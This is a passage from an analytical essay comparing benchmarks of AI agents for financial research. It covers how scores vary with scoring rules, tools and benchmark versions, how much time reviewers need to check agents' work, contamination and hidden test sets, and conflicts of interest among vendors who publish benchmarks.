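| Disclosure analysis | 74.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Accounting adjustments | 60.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Comparable companies | 52.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
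| Earlier transactions | 49.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Financial modeling | 34.5% | Muse Spark 1.2 |

Different models lead different categories, so no single model achieved all of these scores. The categories at the bottom generally require more decisions about what to include. To compare companies, for instance, an analyst has to put their debts and earnings on the same basis, often using footnotes. These are also the tasks where a reviewer most needs to see the assumptions. A bank that wants an agent to build valuation models should pay more attention to the 34.5% than to the overall score.

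### One model with eight scores

It is tempting to compare the 57.6% on DeepFinance with the 58.8% that GPT-5.5 once scored on BigFinanceBench. GPT-5.5's own results show why this would be a mistake:

| Benchmark and agent software | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 58.8% |
| ICBCBench in English, with the DeerFlow agent | 58.67% |
| Finance Agent v2 | 51.76% |
| ICBCBench in English, without an agent framework | 45.09% |
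| FrontierFinance (Samaya), with Finance Agent v2 tools | 43.5% |
| BuySideFlow, with Codex | 36.8% |
| BuySideFlow, with Spider-Agent-Lite | 28.7% |
| FrontierFinance (Samaya), with web search only | 20.7% |

These differences have several causes. The questions differ in difficulty, and some benchmarks kept only questions that models had failed. The scoring rules give different amounts of partial credit. The tools, time limits and judges also vary.

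ICBCBench shows how much the marking method alone can confuse a comparison. OpenAI's deep-research agent scored 71.84% on English reports but only 37.50% on English questions with a checkable answer. Reports earn partial credit and the short questions don't, so most systems would score lower on the questions anyway. Li and colleagues regard gaps like this as evidence that fluent writing hides factual weakness. They may be right, but the rankings are better evidence than the scores, because the agent came first on the English reports and only joint fifth on the English questions.

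Rankings can also change between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra is first on DeepFinance and 31st on Finance Agent v2.1. Inkling 2 Small, which nearly matches the leaders on Finance Agent, is 14th of 22 on DeepFinance with 29.8%. DeepFinance runs each model in the agent software its users would most likely choose, whereas Vals AI's Finance Agent gives every model the same tools, at least in version 2. DeepFinance's tasks are also much longer.

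Even two versions of the same benchmark can rank models differently. Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.8 points on Finance Agent v2 but trails it slightly on v2.1. Because the benchmark changed, the rise in Claude's score from 58.59% to 67.85% doesn't show that the model improved by nine points.

Benchmarks seem to agree more when they share methods. Samaya adapted the Finance Agent v2 tools and used the same three judge models as Vals AI. The eight models whose names clearly match on both leaderboards scored 7 to 12 points lower on Samaya's questions, and Claude Fable 5 ranked first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last of the eight on each. That pattern can help someone choose a model, even though the percentages aren't comparable.

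### Databases, private companies and questions back to the client

Most of these benchmarks test agents on public information. BigFinanceBench gives agents only public sources, and Samaya's experts removed criteria that depended on evidence behind a paywall. Banks and investment firms often start from a commercial database. A reviewer then has to know whether the vendor rearranged the company's figures and when the vendor last changed them. BuySideFlow tests some of these problems, but with only one Chinese database.

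*FORCE-Bench* (2026) covers another kind of private information, the records in the enterprise resource planning (ERP) software that many companies use for orders, invoices and accounts. When an agent researches financial obligations in these records, its answer must link to at least one record, unless it retrieved none. For research on a company's performance, the answer may name only a provider such as Bloomberg. A link is much more useful to a reviewer, who would otherwise have to find the right data series and date.

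Private companies are also largely missing, since they don't usually file annual reports with the SEC. Analysts get these companies' figures from data rooms, where documents may be unaudited and contradict one another. DeepFinance is the main exception in the table, with 21 tasks based on anonymized real data. The benchmarks cover equity research more than lending or commodities, although BuySideFlow includes 93 tasks on bonds and other fixed-income investments.

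None of these benchmarks appears to give an agent credit for asking the client a question. Hahn and colleagues switched off the tool that lets an agent consult its user, so that every run could finish without user input. Li and colleagues started with 6,376 requests from users at financial institutions, selected about 100, and had GPT-5.4 turn vague ones into precise assignments. These choices make grading easier but leave out a skill that analysts use every day. In the Udemy question, for example, a careful analyst might ask what period the "constant $25M" covers.

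An agent that can't ask questions can at least state its assumptions. Haque and colleagues grade reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on whether their assumptions are explicit, specific, justified and tested against other scenarios. Gemini's agent averaged 2.00 and professional analysts at one firm averaged 1.91, so both were about "fair". The analysts scored higher overall, at 2.84 to Gemini's 2.31. An LLM judge assigned these scores, and in a small trial it had agreed with experts on 80% of comparisons.

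### The reviewer's time

An agent may quickly produce work that takes a person hours to check. GPT-5.4 took less than an hour on an average task in Kensho's benchmark, but a client would still need somebody to review the spreadsheet and, if it was bad enough, rebuild it.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that a client's reviewer needs 2.5 hours to examine each spreadsheet and 18.3 hours to rebuild a bad one. Experts would have rebuilt two of GPT-5.4's ten spreadsheets and six of Claude Opus 4.6's:

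- GPT-5.4: 2.5 + (0.2 × 18.3) = 6.2 hours per task
- Claude Opus 4.6: 2.5 + (0.6 × 18.3) = 13.5 hours per task

Neither total includes repairs to the other spreadsheets. GPT-5.4 could still save a lot of time, but much less than its running time suggests. A reader would hardly guess from the two agents' average scores, 70.9% and 61.8%, that one might need twice as much human work as the other.

Grading also differs somewhat from reviewing. Kensho's graders had a detailed rubric, and the benchmark supplies a reference model for each task. A client's reviewer has neither, so they might take longer, or check less and miss mistakes. Haque and colleagues found that grading one research report took each expert tens of hours, so they used an LLM judge.

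None of the ten benchmarks tests whether an analyst can audit an agent's work within a reasonable time. Kensho's question about repairing or rebuilding comes closest, but it measures the effort to correct a spreadsheet after graders have found the faults. A direct test would give analysts several agents' answers, some with planted errors, and record how long the analysts took and how many errors they caught. Giving some analysts the trace and others only the final report would show whether traces help. Mohammadi's experiment with planted faults did something similar for LLM judges.

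A reviewer with limited time also needs to know where to look first. ICBCBench has models state their confidence in each short answer and compares that confidence with how often they are right. If an agent's confidence were reliable, a reviewer could start with the answers it was least sure of. For long reports, the reviewer would need a confidence level for each claim, which ICBCBench doesn't collect.

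### Secret questions and remembered answers

Once benchmark questions and answers are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Agents with web access might also find the answers during a test. Designers therefore often keep some questions secret:

| Benchmark | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | 27 | 450 available for license, 450 for the test |
| BigFinanceBench | 50 | 878 |
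| ICBCBench | 120 | 60 |
| FrontierFinance (Samaya) | 220 | About 4,300 |

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like the one in the QVC rubric. ICBCBench's mix of public and hidden questions is a sensible compromise if the two sets are similar, because a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them before.

Private questions aren't completely secret either. Wang and colleagues ran every model through commercial services, as testers usually must with closed models. Each run sends the questions to outside companies, so secrecy depends partly on how those companies handle them. The rubrics are less exposed, but they still go to whoever runs the judge models.

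Contamination can happen even if the questions never leak. Samaya's questions have fixed dates, so a future model may have learned the answers from ordinary news and filings. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues suggest updating the dates from time to time. They also left out questions that ask for predictions, where knowledge of later events would help most.

Deep FinResearch Bench includes predictions, but Haque and colleagues had agents write their reports after the professional ones had appeared, and in some cases after the companies had announced the results. They told the agents to use only information from before the professional report's date, and nearly all the citations met this restriction. But citations can't show what else an agent read or remembered. The professionals still forecast revenue much better, with an average error of 10.64% compared with 18.65% for the best agent. Two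 agents were slightly more accurate than the professionals on earnings per share, though remembered or leaked results could have affected that comparison.

### Companies that test what they sell

Several of these benchmarks come from vendors, including Rogo and Julius (the company behind DeepFinance), which both sell AI agents. Neither company included its own product in its published ranking, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they still chose the questions and decided what counts as good work, and a difficult benchmark that stresses auditability is useful publicity for a company that offers auditable research.

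Samaya ranks its own agent first. Samaya had over 4,500 annotated questions and kept about 4,300 of them for internal development and future releases. If it used any of those to improve its agent, the agent had practice with the same experts' style that no competitor had. Samaya also blocked documents in its own index that were dated after the cutoff, while the other systems were only told to respect the date. Samaya claims its agent costs less than half as much as Claude Fable 5, but that comparison includes only language model costs, not data and search services, which are a large part of what Samaya built.

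*FinFIRST* includes its developers' own finance model, Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin, which came 11th of 15 on points, and emphasizes the model's strong sourcing rather than its rank. An outside test is the best check on such claims. On Finance Agent v2, run by Vals AI, the same model scored 54.93%, compared with 30.31% for the general version, Ling 3.0 Flash. This supports the claim that the finance version is better at financial research, but not the claim about its sourcing, which Vals AI doesn't score separately.

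Vals AI has a commercial interest of its own, because it licenses 450 questions selected to match the secret test's mix of categories and difficulty. A developer who buys them can practice on very similar material. The published scores use only the secret questions, so a higher score may reflect real improvement or familiarity with how Vals AI writes questions. A list of the developers that bought a license would help readers judge the ranking.
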